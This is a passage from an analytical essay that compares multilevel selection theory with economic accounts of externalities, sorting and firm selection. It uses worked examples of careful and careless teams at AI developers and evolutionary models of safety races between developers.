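| Testing wins business for the whole developer | positive | positive | positive |
| Fast teams take a larger share of a fixed budget | negative | negative | zero |
| Testing benefits only the team that tests | none | zero | positive |

The last column assumes that developers differ in their average trait. The group coefficient has the same sign as the externality in every row, but the between-developer term does not always. In the bottom row, developers with more careful teams grow faster because more of their teams are doing well, even though no team has helped another.

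The paper's own conclusion gives less support to the relabelling view. It argues that each method assumes a different causal explanation, and that only an experimental intervention can show which is true of a given population. On this account, multilevel selection makes claims that evidence could refute. But the question those claims answer is whether an individual does well in its own right or at its group-mates' expense, and an economist would ask that about any externality. The paper also accepts that a theory without levels predicts the same change in how common a trait is.

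### Writers who use both vocabularies

Some of the keenest advocates of bringing evolution into social science translate their own ideas into economic terms. Rönn also calls his "Darwinian demons" multipolar traps, Moloch, social dilemmas and the race to the bottom. To explain why the demons are hard to escape, he uses a payoff table for fishing fleets deciding whether to respect a quota. The table shows why each fleet overfishes whatever the others do. He introduces selection afterwards, when fleets that overfish do better and others copy them.

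Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, works in the other direction, using biology to explain economic competition. His book defends the prediction that economists will one day regard Charles Darwin, not Adam Smith, as the founder of their discipline. He later admitted that the prediction was "a cheap marketing tactic", though one he thought he could defend. An essay adapted from the book begins with the antlers of bull elk, which can span more than four feet and weigh more than forty pounds. Large antlers help a bull win fights for mates, but they seriously handicap him when wolves chase him into the trees. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win the same fights and more of them would escape the wolves. Similarly, a job applicant in a £1,200 suit has an edge over rivals in £500 suits, but if they all spend £1,200, nobody is any more likely to get the job.

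Frank's remedy for such arms races in spending is a steeply progressive tax on what each household consumes. *The Darwin Economy* (Frank 2012) gives the general principle of taxing harmful behaviour instead of prohibiting it. Economists would usually recommend the same for an externality, even without the elk example. In their 2015 conversation, *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin. Here's Why*, Wilson and Frank agree that evolution rewards relative success while standard economic theory is built on absolute success. But Frank adds that economists could easily put relative position into their models, and that he has done so himself. He recalls that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on hearing the argument, called the effect a "context externality".

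Rönn and Frank provide good evidence that harmful selection can often be redescribed in terms of externalities, but weaker evidence on whether levels of selection add anything. Frank's elk compete as individuals, and having bulls with smaller antlers doesn't help one herd outgrow another. Rönn's fishing fleets likewise form a single population. An example can test whether levels add anything only if selection acts both within groups and between them.

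### Two developers and one externality

In an example with two developers of 100 teams each, 80 teams are careful at the first and 20 at the second. As before, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, so a careless team multiplies by 1 plus the share of careful teams at its developer, and a careful team multiplies by 0.1 less.

| | First developer | Second developer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful teams at the start | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
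| Growth of a careful team | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | |
| Growth of a careless team | × 1.8 | × 1.2 | |
| Careful teams at the end | 136 of 172 (79.1%) | 22 of 118 (18.6%) | 158 of 290 (54.5%) |

The share of careful teams falls within both developers but rises overall. In the Price equation, the between-developer term is +0.056 and the within-developer term is −0.011, which add up to the overall rise of about 4.5 percentage points.

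If each developer instead has 50 careful teams, every careful team multiplies by 1.4 and every careless one by 1.5, so the careful share falls from 50% to 48.3%. Each careful team still gives up 0.1 and produces a benefit of 1 for its developer, and the industry ends up the same size, at 290 teams. Care declines here even though the externality is the same as in the previous case, where care spread.

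Given this example, anyone who argues that levels of selection only rename externalities must concede that nobody can predict the direction of change from the cost, the benefit and the overall share of careful teams, however accurately they measure them. Looking inside developers doesn't help, because care declines inside every one of them either way. Wilson makes this complaint about people who dismiss the evolution of altruism by looking only at the negative component within groups.

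Defenders of levels must concede, too, that an economist can make the prediction without them. The economist also has to know where the careful teams work. In the first industry, the average careful team belongs to a developer in which 68% of teams are careful, and the average careless team to one in which 32% are. Careful teams therefore receive most of the benefits that careful teams produce. From these percentages, ordinary arithmetic gives average growth of 1.58 for careful teams and 1.32 for careless ones.

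Even the size of the group effect depends on the method used to calculate it. Contextual analysis attributes +0.062 of the change to the group and −0.017 to the individual, while the Price equation attributes +0.056 to the group and −0.011 to the individual. The total is +0.045 either way, and the choice of method doesn't change the numbers of careful and careless teams.

The rise is also temporary if nothing else changes. Repeating the calculation shows that the share of careful teams in the industry peaks at about 69% after seven or eight periods. By then nearly all teams belong to the first developer, where the share of careful teams is still falling, so the industry's share starts to fall too. Careful teams will last only if something keeps bringing them together.

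### Sorting is economics too

An economist can reply that economists have long studied how people sort into groups. In 1956 Charles Tiebout argued that households choose among towns with different taxes and services, so people who want good schools and will pay for them tend to live in the same towns. He was writing about local public goods, and a careful developer's reputation is something like a local public good for its teams. Researchers who care about testing might similarly choose to work for a developer that tests a lot.

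Bergstrom provides a measure for this, the index of assortativity. It is the careful share that a careful team can expect to find in its group, minus the share that a careless team can expect to find. In the example it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 when the developers differ and zero when they are alike. If *a* is the index, careful teams gain ground when

$$ab > c$$

This counts each team as a member of its own group. Bergstrom instead subtracts from a team's cost the *b*/*N* that the team gets back, which makes little difference with 100 teams. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the index has to exceed 0.1. A split of 66 careful teams at one developer and 34 at the other is just enough, but 65 and 35 is not. Care can therefore still spread when the two developers are much more alike than in the example.

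The index also helps explain how sorting might arise. If developers could see which teams were careful, and could refuse entry, the careful ones would admit only each other and the index would be 1. In practice, someone who is careful in a job interview may not be careful under a deadline. Bergstrom considers players with visible but imperfect labels. Everyone wants careful partners, so those who look careful pair up, and the rest pair with each other. Sorting is then strongest when both types are common. If nearly everybody is careless, most of those who look careful are careless too, and the label is of little use. The result can be a stable mixture of the two types.

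But by Bergstrom's own condition, such labels cannot help careful teams get started. When careful teams are very rare, the index is close to zero, so they still pay the cost and receive almost none of the benefit. *Why Multilevel Selection Matters* (Field 2005) focuses on this stage. Field is also an economist, but he considers multilevel selection the only coherent account of how behaviour that would have been altruistic when it first appeared, and was still rare, could persist and spread. He is explaining human inclinations over evolutionary time, though. An AI developer does not have to wait for careful teams to find each other by chance, because a founder can deliberately hire them.

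So the appeal to sorting is fair, because Tiebout's theory was about public goods from the start. But it narrows the claim that levels of selection only rename externalities, since explaining the difference between the two industries takes sorting as well as externalities. Together they are enough, at least for one period and with a known distribution of teams. Economics has also drawn on genetics. For pairs, Bergstrom's index reduces to a correlation that the geneticist Sewall Wright used in 1921 to describe how alike mates are.

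### The same dispute over kin selection

The biologists' dispute over whether group selection differs from kin selection involves similar algebra. William Hamilton's rule is that an animal will evolve to help a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). Bergstrom shows that, under simple inheritance and random mating, relatedness equals his index of assortativity. Hamilton's rule is then a special case of the condition for careful teams, in which helpers tend to be grouped with other helpers because they are related.

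Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, report that most biologists consider the two theories formally equivalent, because they divide the same total change in different ways. Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, argues that if researchers describe an adaptation correctly at both levels, the approaches are "different in name only". He compares group living to a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket returns one dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. Four people who pool their money do better without any of them sacrificing anything. The lottery fits cases like group hunting, where each member gains by joining in, better than it fits the team that is $90,000 worse off for testing.

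Marín and colleagues (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, searched 2,950 articles and found 280 studies with empirical support for selection at more than one level, in organisms from viruses to humans. These findings refute the view that group selection never happens, but not the view that multilevel selection theory only renames externalities. If two theories are equivalent, as Kramer and Meunier note, evidence for one cannot count against the other.

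The equivalence holds when a group's success is simply the average success of its members, but some theorists deny that it still holds once whole groups split or die out at different times. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, tries to answer part of this objection. He argues that if groups have a maximum size, a type of member cannot take over in the long run while the groups it forms die out, because it can keep multiplying only by filling new groups. Selection on groups therefore cannot be wholly independent of selection on their members. He still thinks a weaker kind of independence makes sense, and proposes a new way to divide the Price equation to capture it. His argument is less secure for AI developers, because they can increase their staff many times over without splitting.

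## The case that survival, inheritance and splitting change the prediction

In the examples so far, developers grew at different rates, but none closed or split. On the added-dynamics view, those are the events that matter most. In *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations*, van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009) use "group selection" to mean that some groups survive and reproduce more than others, so that groups that function badly die out and more successful ones replace them. They note that firms can be groups in this sense, although economists usually treat a firm as an individual.

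The models that support the added-dynamics view come mostly from biology and anthropology. None of them is about AI, so in what follows, teams stand in for the individuals in the original models and developers stand in for the groups.

### Developers that stay together

Under the Iron Rule of Selfishness, care dies out if the teams' game is a dilemma and chance decides who works with whom. In 1976 Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel found that long-lived groups can escape this result. Bergstrom presents their model as a generalisation of Maynard Smith's haystacks in which each group has *N* founders and stays intact for a time *T*. In a group where a share *x* is careful, careless teams grow at the rate *a* + *bx* and careful teams at *a* + *bx* − *c*, where *a* is growth that has nothing to do with testing. (Bergstrom's article gives the two rates the wrong way round at one point, but the careful teams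 are the ones that bear the cost.)

When *T* is short, only one outcome is stable. All teams end up careful if *b*/*N* is greater than *c* and careless if it is smaller. When *T* is long enough and *b* is greater than *c*, an industry of careful teams and an industry of careless teams are both stable.

Suppose nearly every team is careful, and one careless team founds a developer with 99 careful ones. The careless team does better than the others at first, but its descendants gradually take over the developer and the shared benefit disappears. They then grow more slowly than careful teams at wholly careful developers. If the developer lasts long enough, these later losses outweigh the early gains, so carefulness is stable. Carelessness is stable too, because in an industry where nearly every team is careless, a lone careful team gives up growth by being careful and gets almost nothing back.

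The growth rates also show how long is long enough. A lone careless team leaves fewer descendants than a team at a wholly careful developer when

$$(b-c)\,T > \frac{b}{c}\,\ln\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-cT}}$$

The left side is the growth that careful teams get from one another, and the right side is the growth that the careless team gets from its careful colleagues before they disappear. Suppose the benefit adds 100 percentage points a year to growth and the cost subtracts 10. A developer with 100 founding teams then has to last about 39 years, and one with 20 founding teams about 14. If both rates are a tenth as large, the times are ten times as long. DeepMind, one of the older AI developers, was founded in 2010, so this mechanism looks slow for the AI industry.

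A defender of the relabelling view can reply, as with Maynard Smith's mice, that the founders of a long-lived group face an assurance problem rather than a dilemma. But the yearly payoffs are the same whether developers last two years or fifty, and neither *b* nor *c* measures how long they will last.

Real groups dissolve at different times, and people move between them. Bergstrom reports that other models allow for this and give groups with more defectors a higher risk of dying out. Cooperation can survive in these models too, and is more likely to if each group has few founders, few members move between groups, and selfish groups die out much faster than cooperative ones.

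### Norms that enforce themselves

Some safety practices put a team at no disadvantage once its colleagues have adopted them. A team that skips its tests only delays itself if the developer's reviewers refuse to approve untested models, but a team that insists on tests misses its release date if nobody else at the developer waits for them. Either pattern can persist because no team gains by departing from it alone. According to game theory's folk theorem, almost any pattern of behaviour can persist in this way when the same people interact indefinitely, so the theory does little to predict which pattern will occur.

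In 1990 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed that competition between groups determines which norms survive. Groups with more useful norms outgrow or replace the others, and selection within groups doesn't counteract this, because nobody gains by breaking a norm that the rest of the group enforces. In a passage that Bergstrom quotes, they predict that "the egoistically enforced equilibria with the greatest group benefit will prevail".

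*Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) expresses the idea in two terms. If a share *x* of a developer's teams test fully, every team there gains *gx*. A team that tests also does better than one that doesn't by $s(x - \tilde{x})$, which is negative when *x* is below the tipping point $\tilde{x}$. With a tipping point of 50%, a developer where 60% of teams test moves towards 100%, and one where 40% test moves towards zero. In the earlier example of two developers, the share of careful teams fell within each developer, so the industry's gain was temporary. Here full testing persists at the developer that started at 60%, and if that developer grows or splits faster than the other, the industry's gain can last.

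This works only if groups stay different. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people, with half the groups starting with one norm and half with the other. In each round, people compared themselves with someone else, who came from another group 2% of the time, and were more likely to copy that person if he or she was doing better. When the tendency to copy success was weak, the share of variation that lay between groups fell from 100% to about 20%. When it was strong, the share settled at about 80%. Neither norm benefited the group in this simulation, so it shows that differences between groups can persist, but not that the better norm spreads.

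The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman and their co-authors had reached less favourable conclusions from models in which mixing between groups overwhelms adaptation within them. Boyd and colleagues think both sets of models are logically sound, so the disagreement is about facts. They also concede that costly altruism cannot spread in their own model, because no group favours it. The theory therefore covers a testing rule that reviewers enforce, but not extra tests that a team runs at its own expense and nobody checks.

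Where a norm enforces itself within a group, even very weak competition between groups can spread it. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2025) models groups that meet in pairs, with the winner replacing the loser with a copy of itself. If full cooperation is stable inside a group and also helps the group win, any amount of such competition eventually makes the whole population cooperate. But this may take a long time. Bergstrom cites an estimate, based on the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea, that a rare advantageous custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to replace a common one if it spread only through the extinction and splitting of groups.

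This does not apply to Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, which can settle into either racing or pacing when the danger is moderate. Each of those outcomes involves both firms, so a pacing developer and a racing developer are not two groups with different self-enforcing norms. Competition between them therefore cannot select the better outcome. Selecting it would require competition among several separate industries, or perhaps several states.

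### Developers that split

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which competition between groups arises without anyone comparing the groups. In terms of teams and developers, it works as follows:

1. There are *m* developers, each with room for at most *n* teams. Careful teams pay *c* to give a colleague *b*, and careless teams pay nothing.
2. One team at a time reproduces. Teams with higher payoffs are more likely to do so, and the new team has the same habits and joins the same developer.
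3. When a developer exceeds *n* teams, it occasionally splits in two, with chance deciding which teams go where. Another developer, also chosen by chance, then closes, so that there are still *m*.
4. The rest of the time, an overfull developer doesn't split, and one of its teams closes instead.

Developers with more careful teams reach the maximum size sooner and so split more often. Traulsen and Nowak assumed that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, that no team changes developer, and that splits are rare enough for each developer to become wholly careful or wholly careless in between. With many large groups, selection then favours care, meaning that careful teams are more likely to take over the industry than they would be by chance, when

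$$\frac{b}{c} > 1 + \frac{n}{m}$$

Suppose there are five developers with 1,000 staff each, and each member of staff has their own habits. For a habit to spread, its benefit to colleagues must then be more than 1 + 1,000/5 = 201 times its cost. If whole teams carry the habits and each developer has 20 teams, the threshold falls to 1 + 20/5 = 5 times the cost. The benefit in the testing example was 10 times the cost, so the model predicts that, with the same payoffs, full testing will spread if teams pass it on as a unit and die out if each engineer decides whether to do it.

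With only five groups, however, the correction for finite populations matters. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give a formula that replaces *n*/*m* with (*n* − 1)/(*m* − 2) when selection is equally strong at both levels. The two thresholds then rise from 201 to 334 and from 5 to about 7.3. For two developers the denominator is zero, so no benefit is large enough to meet the threshold.

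The assumption that developers close at random is also odd for an industry in which some presumably deserve to fail. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) instead makes some groups more likely to die than others, as might happen in a war or a famine. An AI developer is also unlikely to split just because it has become large. The formula is best read as showing the direction in which the number and size of developers affect the result, and the 5 and the 201 are not estimates for the real industry.

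de Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026), in *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, extend the model to 1,000 types of microbe. They divided a population of at most 120 individuals into between two and six groups and compared the results with a single group of the same total size. With more groups, the types living together were more often pairs in which each does best when it is common, and less often pairs that coexist. Self-enforcing norms have the same structure, so division into groups may itself make such norms more common. All the simulations used a single randomly generated set of payoffs, though, so the result may not be general.

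### How strong between-developer competition must be

With very many developers, differential equations can track the whole distribution of careful shares. Let *f*(*x*) be the density of developers at which a share *x* of teams is careful, and let *G*(*x*) = (*b* − *c*)*x* be the average payoff at such a developer. In the model that Cooney and colleagues describe, the distribution changes according to

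$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[c\,x(1-x)f\big] + \lambda f\,\big[G(x)-\bar{G}\big]$$

The first term moves every developer towards carelessness. The second makes developers more common if their average payoff is above the industry average $\bar{G}$, and λ is the strength of this competition between developers relative to the competition within them. Care survives in the long run only if λ exceeds

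$$\lambda^* = \frac{c\,\theta}{b-c}$$

Here *c* is what a team gains by being careless among careful colleagues, and *b* − *c* is the advantage of an entirely careful developer over an entirely careless one. An economist would know both. But θ measures how scarce almost entirely careful developers are at the start, with a higher θ meaning there are fewer of them.

Suppose that *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 as before, λ = 0.2, and the average developer starts out 50% careful in each of two industries. In one, developers are spread evenly from wholly careless to wholly careful. In the other, they bunch in the middle, with a density of 6*x*(1 − *x*).

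| | Spread evenly | Bunched in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average careful share at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Developers that are more than 90% careful | 10% | 2.8% |
| θ | 1 | 2 |
| Competition needed (λ*) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Careful share in the long run | 44% | 0% |

Care survives in one industry and disappears from the other, even though both have the same payoffs, the same average and equally strong competition between developers. I know of no better illustration of the added-dynamics view in these models.

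But it depends on having so many developers that some are always arbitrarily close to wholly careful. Five developers are too few for that, and it matters more whether one particular developer is wholly careful and stays that way.

Even when care survives, selection within developers limits how common it becomes. Cooney's model builds on one by Luo and Mattingly, in which a careless team's advantage is constant. According to *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018), the population in that earlier model settles into a stable mixture if λ is greater than θ. The average careful share in that mixture works out at 1 − θ/λ. When θ is 1, the share is 50% if λ is 2 and 90% if λ is 10, and it never reaches 100%.

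The drag is worse when a mixture of careful and careless teams is best for the developer. Suppose that careful teams partly duplicate each other's work, so that the average payoff is 0.9*x* − 0.6*x*². The payoff then peaks at 0.3375 when 75% of teams are careful, and falls to 0.3 when all of them are. Cooney and colleagues show that the long-run average payoff can never exceed that of a wholly careful group, however strong the competition between groups. With extremely strong competition, developers end up close to 50% careful, which also yields 0.3. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection. The shadow also seems to persist in Alexiou and Cooney's model of paired contests, though that result rests partly on simulations and a conjectured formula.

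Their results also bear on sorting, which economists can count as part of their own field. In the industry whose developers bunch in the middle, suppose that a team has a 5% chance of being matched with a colleague of its own type and otherwise meets colleagues at random. Care would then last only if its benefit were more than 20 times its cost with sorting alone, more than 11 times with competition between developers alone, or more than about 7.3 times with both. Testing, whose benefit is 10 times its cost, therefore survives only when sorting and competition work together.

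Another version lets effort vary. Greater effort by cooperators helps their group but makes free-riding more tempting. If defectors make no effort and θ equals λ, the average payoff is highest when cooperators make half the effort that would be best for a group of cooperators. A moderate testing standard might therefore do more good in the long run than a strict one that careless teams can exploit.

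*The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models, including Luo's and Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally with every other. That assumption may be roughly right for the few developers at the frontier, but it is less accurate for smaller ones that serve a single country or industry.

### What the Price equation leaves out

Many arguments that group selection is equivalent to something simpler start from the Price equation. Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017), in *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, object that the equation is "not really a model". The equation divides the change over one generation into parts by counting individuals. A biologist may label one part "group selection" even if no group has been born or has died.

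One approach begins with the rates at which individuals reproduce and die, given the state of the population, and works out what follows. To include selection among groups, the model also needs the rates at which groups split and go extinct, and a rule for what the offshoots inherit. Under this approach, a trait evolved by group selection if it disappears when group splitting and extinction are switched off and everything else is left unchanged.

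The earlier example of two developers fails this test. Its between-developer term was positive, but neither developer split or closed, so there is no splitting or closing to switch off. Doebeli and colleagues would call it individual selection in a structured population, and an economist could explain it fully by externalities and sorting. Traulsen and Nowak's model can pass because, if developers never split or close, only selection within each developer remains, and it favours the careless teams.

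The equivalence proofs built on the Price equation show that two ways of dividing a known change give the same total. They don't show that a theory without group events could have predicted the change, because the equation needs each developer's growth and internal change as inputs for every period. If the more careful developer in the two-developer example had split, the later figures could have been different, and the equation would have reflected the difference only once those figures were known. Van den Bergh and Gowdy describe a related mistake, the averaging fallacy, in which someone averages the success of individuals across all groups and attributes the whole result to individual selection. They say this rules out group selection by definition without showing that it is wrong.

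The objection has limits. Whether growth without splitting should be called "group selection" is partly a question of terminology, and such growth changes an industry whatever we call it. Also, some claims that group and kin selection are equivalent don't depend on the Price equation. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) argued in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* that the two are one process, responding directly to Traulsen and Nowak's model, which includes group births and deaths. But even if they are right, kin selection works in that model because splitting and local reproduction keep similar individuals together, so an economist would have to include the same events to get the same answer.

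### Predictions that payoffs alone do not give

Applied to AI developers, the models yield five predictions about safety practices that would not follow from the costs and benefits alone:

1. **The distribution of a practice matters as well as its average.** If full testing is concentrated at a few developers, it should last longer than if every developer does a moderate amount. Losing one wholly careful developer should therefore do more damage than an equal fall in testing spread across the industry. An economist who knows the distribution can work out the next period's change, as in the two-developer example, but the long-run result also depends on which developers survive and split.

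2. **History matters.** Cohen and Eshel's long-lived groups can remain careful or careless under the same payoffs, depending on where they started. A temporary shock that removes a practice could therefore remove it for good. Inherited practices should also change slowly. If customers stop paying for a test, a calculating developer drops it as soon as it notices, whereas an inherited practice declines only as the teams that keep it lose ground. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also behave differently under the same payoffs, but because of expectations, which a credible announcement could change overnight.

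3. **More and smaller developers should make care easier to sustain.** In Traulsen and Nowak's formula, dividing 100 teams among ten developers instead of five lowers the required ratio of benefit to cost from 5 to 2. This seems to be the opposite of the race models, in which extra competitors usually increase the danger. The two can both be true, because the formula concerns benefits to colleagues and the race models concern a disaster that strikes everyone. In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, where benefits can cross group boundaries, a population of many small groups finds it harder to sustain cooperation that helps everyone. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) complicates matters further. Dividing 120 individuals into groups increased cooperation when its benefit was 1.5, reduced it when the benefit was 3, and made no difference when it was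 6. The direction of this prediction is therefore less secure than that of the others.

4. **Copying can help or hurt, depending on what developers copy.** Cooney and colleagues treat a group that copies another's whole composition as equivalent to a group that dies and gives way to the other's offspring. If developers adopt the complete safety policy of a successful rival, selection can work even when hardly any of them close. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, find that imitation between groups can spread useful norms quickly and combine norms that arose in different places. But if habits leak steadily between developers as staff move, and nothing inside each developer enforces its own norm, the differences that selection needs will disappear.

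5. **It matters who leaves when a developer splits.** Suppose that a developer has 50 careful and 50 careless teams, and 20 teams leave to start another. If chance decides who goes, both developers are 50% careful on average, and care continues to decline. If all 20 are careful, the new developer is 100% careful and the old one 37.5%. The industry's average hasn't changed, but Bergstrom's index of assortativity has risen from zero to 0.25, well above the 0.1 that full testing needs in order to spread. Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021), in *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, find a cost to such selective departures. Very small offshoots are best at leaving cheaters behind, but in communities that depend on several species, they may lack one they need. A few safety researchers who leave together might likewise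 lack the engineers and salespeople to run a company. In the microbial model, migration between groups makes single-cell offshoots the best choice again, which suggests that a small, careful group of founders could hire the missing skills later, at the risk of bringing in less careful habits with them.

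## Firm selection and imitation without levels

By 1950, economists were already using natural selection to explain how businesses behave. On the firm-selection view, multilevel selection should be compared with evolutionary economics, which already includes both selection and imitation in a single population of firms. Comparing multilevel selection only with a payoff table whose players never change would make it look more original than it is.

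### Survival without calculation

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the assumption that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, every choice has a range of possible outcomes, so a firm cannot know which choice will earn the most. To survive, it needs only a positive profit, which it can earn by being better than its actual competitors, whether through skill or luck.

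Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road has the petrol can predict where the traffic will be later, although none of the drivers planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves too, even though nobody has changed route.

As a second example, suppose that wages rise and every employer reports in a survey that it has not changed the size of its workforce. Firms that already used less labour still have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Legal liability could affect AI developers in the same way. If a court ruling made accidents more expensive and no developer changed its testing, those that already tested more would lose less money and come to make up more of the industry. In the Price equation, the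 whole change would be in the between-developer term, and one could predict it without knowing anything about the teams inside each developer.

Alchian also warns that a firm may survive by luck. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless we know how many firms started and what risks they took. With only a handful of leading AI developers, it is hard to tell whether a careful one prospered because of its care.

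Firms try to learn from success, but they often cannot tell what caused it, so they copy whatever the successful firms have in common. Sometimes an inaccurate copy works better than the original, and other firms then copy that. Alchian treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, innovation as the counterpart of mutation, and positive profits as the counterpart of natural selection, but his analogy does not cover firms that split in two.

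### What firms pass on

Imitation explains how a practice spreads from one firm to another, but not why a firm keeps doing the same thing from year to year. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Winter and Nelson 1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argue that it does so because it follows routines. They name Alchian and the economist Joseph Schumpeter among their predecessors.

Van den Bergh and Gowdy describe a routine as involving several skilled people who have learned to work together. Nobody, including the boss, knows all of it, and no manual fully records it, so a firm that loses a routine may struggle to get it back. Release testing at an AI developer could easily be like this. The written procedure might list the tests but not mention that one engineer always recognises which odd results deserve a second look. Routines can still improve, and Nelson and Winter (2002),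 in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, describe them as the product of both learning and selection.

Winter and Nelson compared routines to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, develop the comparison by distinguishing habits and routines, which get copied, from the firms that compete. What happens to a routine depends partly on how well its firm does. People pick up habits by imitating behaviour they can see, so a rival might copy a developer's published test reports without acquiring the judgement that went into them. Hodgson and Knudsen want to build a theory with several levels on the distinction between routines and firms, so not all evolutionary economists hold the firm-selection view.

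Mainstream economists have models of selection too. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model, firms enter an industry without knowing how efficient they are and learn this from their own costs. The efficient ones expand, while others leave. In Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model, a firm's productivity changes from year to year, but a productive firm is likely to stay productive for a while. A firm leaves when its productivity falls too low. New firms pay to enter and draw their starting productivity from a fixed distribution, regardless of what their founders did before.

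| Theory | Can firms fail? | What carries over? | Can firms split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and imitation (1950) | Yes | Firms copy successful rivals | No |
| Routines (1982) | Yes | Routines persist within firms and can spread by imitation | No |
| Learning about efficiency (1982) | Yes | Each firm keeps its underlying efficiency | No |
| Changing productivity (1992) | Yes | Each firm keeps some of its productivity from year to year | No |

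Evolutionary economics already includes survival and heredity, but its basic versions do not include founders who leave one firm and take its practices to another.

### Developers that copy the winner

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies selection and imitation to an AI race. In the basic version, developers from a population of 100 race in pairs. Safe developers pay a cost *c* in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe ones pay nothing and advance at a higher speed *s*, but with probability $p_r$ they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. The two share an income *b* each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. Others may also discover an unsafe developer's conduct, in which case it loses that round's income.

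The paper's main example sets *c* at 1, *b* at 4, *s* at 1.5 and *B* at 10,000. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is then worth 100 per round, so the ordinary income hardly matters. Leaving it out gives these average payoffs per round:

| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 150(1 − $p_r$) | 75(1 − $p_r$) |

Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but reach it in two-thirds the time, so their payoff before any setback is 75 per round instead of 50.

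Developers do not work out the best response to this table. Now and then, one compares its average payoff, $f_A$, with another's, $f_B$, and adopts the other's practice with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

The number β measures how much success influences copying. When β is zero, a developer copies another with a probability of 50%, regardless of what either earns. When β is 0.1, as in the paper's main example, a developer copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. Developers also occasionally try a practice at random, so a practice that has died out can come back.

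Suppose that everyone is safe, the risk of a setback is 60%, and one developer becomes unsafe. It averages 60 per round, while the others average about 49.5. Any safe developer that compares itself with the unsafe one has about a 74% chance of copying it. As more developers become unsafe, everyone earns less, but the advantage of being unsafe grows from about 10 per round to about 30. Eventually nearly all are unsafe and earn 30 per round, though they could all have earned 50 by staying safe.

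Two conditions mark the limits of this problem. Developers are better off if all are safe when 50 is more than 75(1 − $p_r$), which means a risk above one third. But copying favours safe development only if it pays better in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, which requires 50 to be more than 225(1 − $p_r$), or a risk above about 78%. In general, safe development is better for developers as a group but unsafe development spreads when

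$$1-\frac{1}{s} < p_r < 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

Unsafe development spreads below this range, where it also gives developers higher payoffs, and safe development spreads above it. The upper limit of the range rises when more than two teams compete in each race, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

"Better" here refers only to the developers' own payoffs. Han and colleagues find the same limits for short races when a setback also harms the other competitors, but they leave out harm to the public. They argue against regulation at risks below one third because it would hold back useful innovation. That conclusion might not follow if a setback also harmed a million users.

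Very long races can have the opposite problem. When a race lasts a million rounds, the prize matters much less than the regular income, and developers may mostly stay safe even where they would earn more by all taking risks. Some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), reports that punishing all unsafe development also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment avoids this.

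In the model, an industry's starting point can determine where it ends up, without any second level of selection. At risks between one third and two thirds, a developer does better to be unsafe whatever its rival does, so developers face a free-rider problem. From two thirds up to 78%, a developer does better to be safe if its rival is safe, so they face an assurance problem. At a risk of 70%, for example, developers do better to be safe once more than about 82% of them are. An industry that starts with 90% of its developers safe will therefore tend to become wholly safe, while one that starts with 70% safe will tend to become wholly unsafe, even though the payoffs are the same in both. Random changes of practice can eventually push either industry past the tipping point, but that may take a very long time.

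Still, the two limits depend only on the speed advantage and the risk of a setback, both of which are part of the payoffs. A game theorist could have derived the upper limit by asking which practice has the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The evolutionary model also explains how developers could come to adopt that practice without anyone making this comparison. In the model, no developer closes or splits, and each follows one strategy as if it were a single person.

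### An experiment with paired rivals

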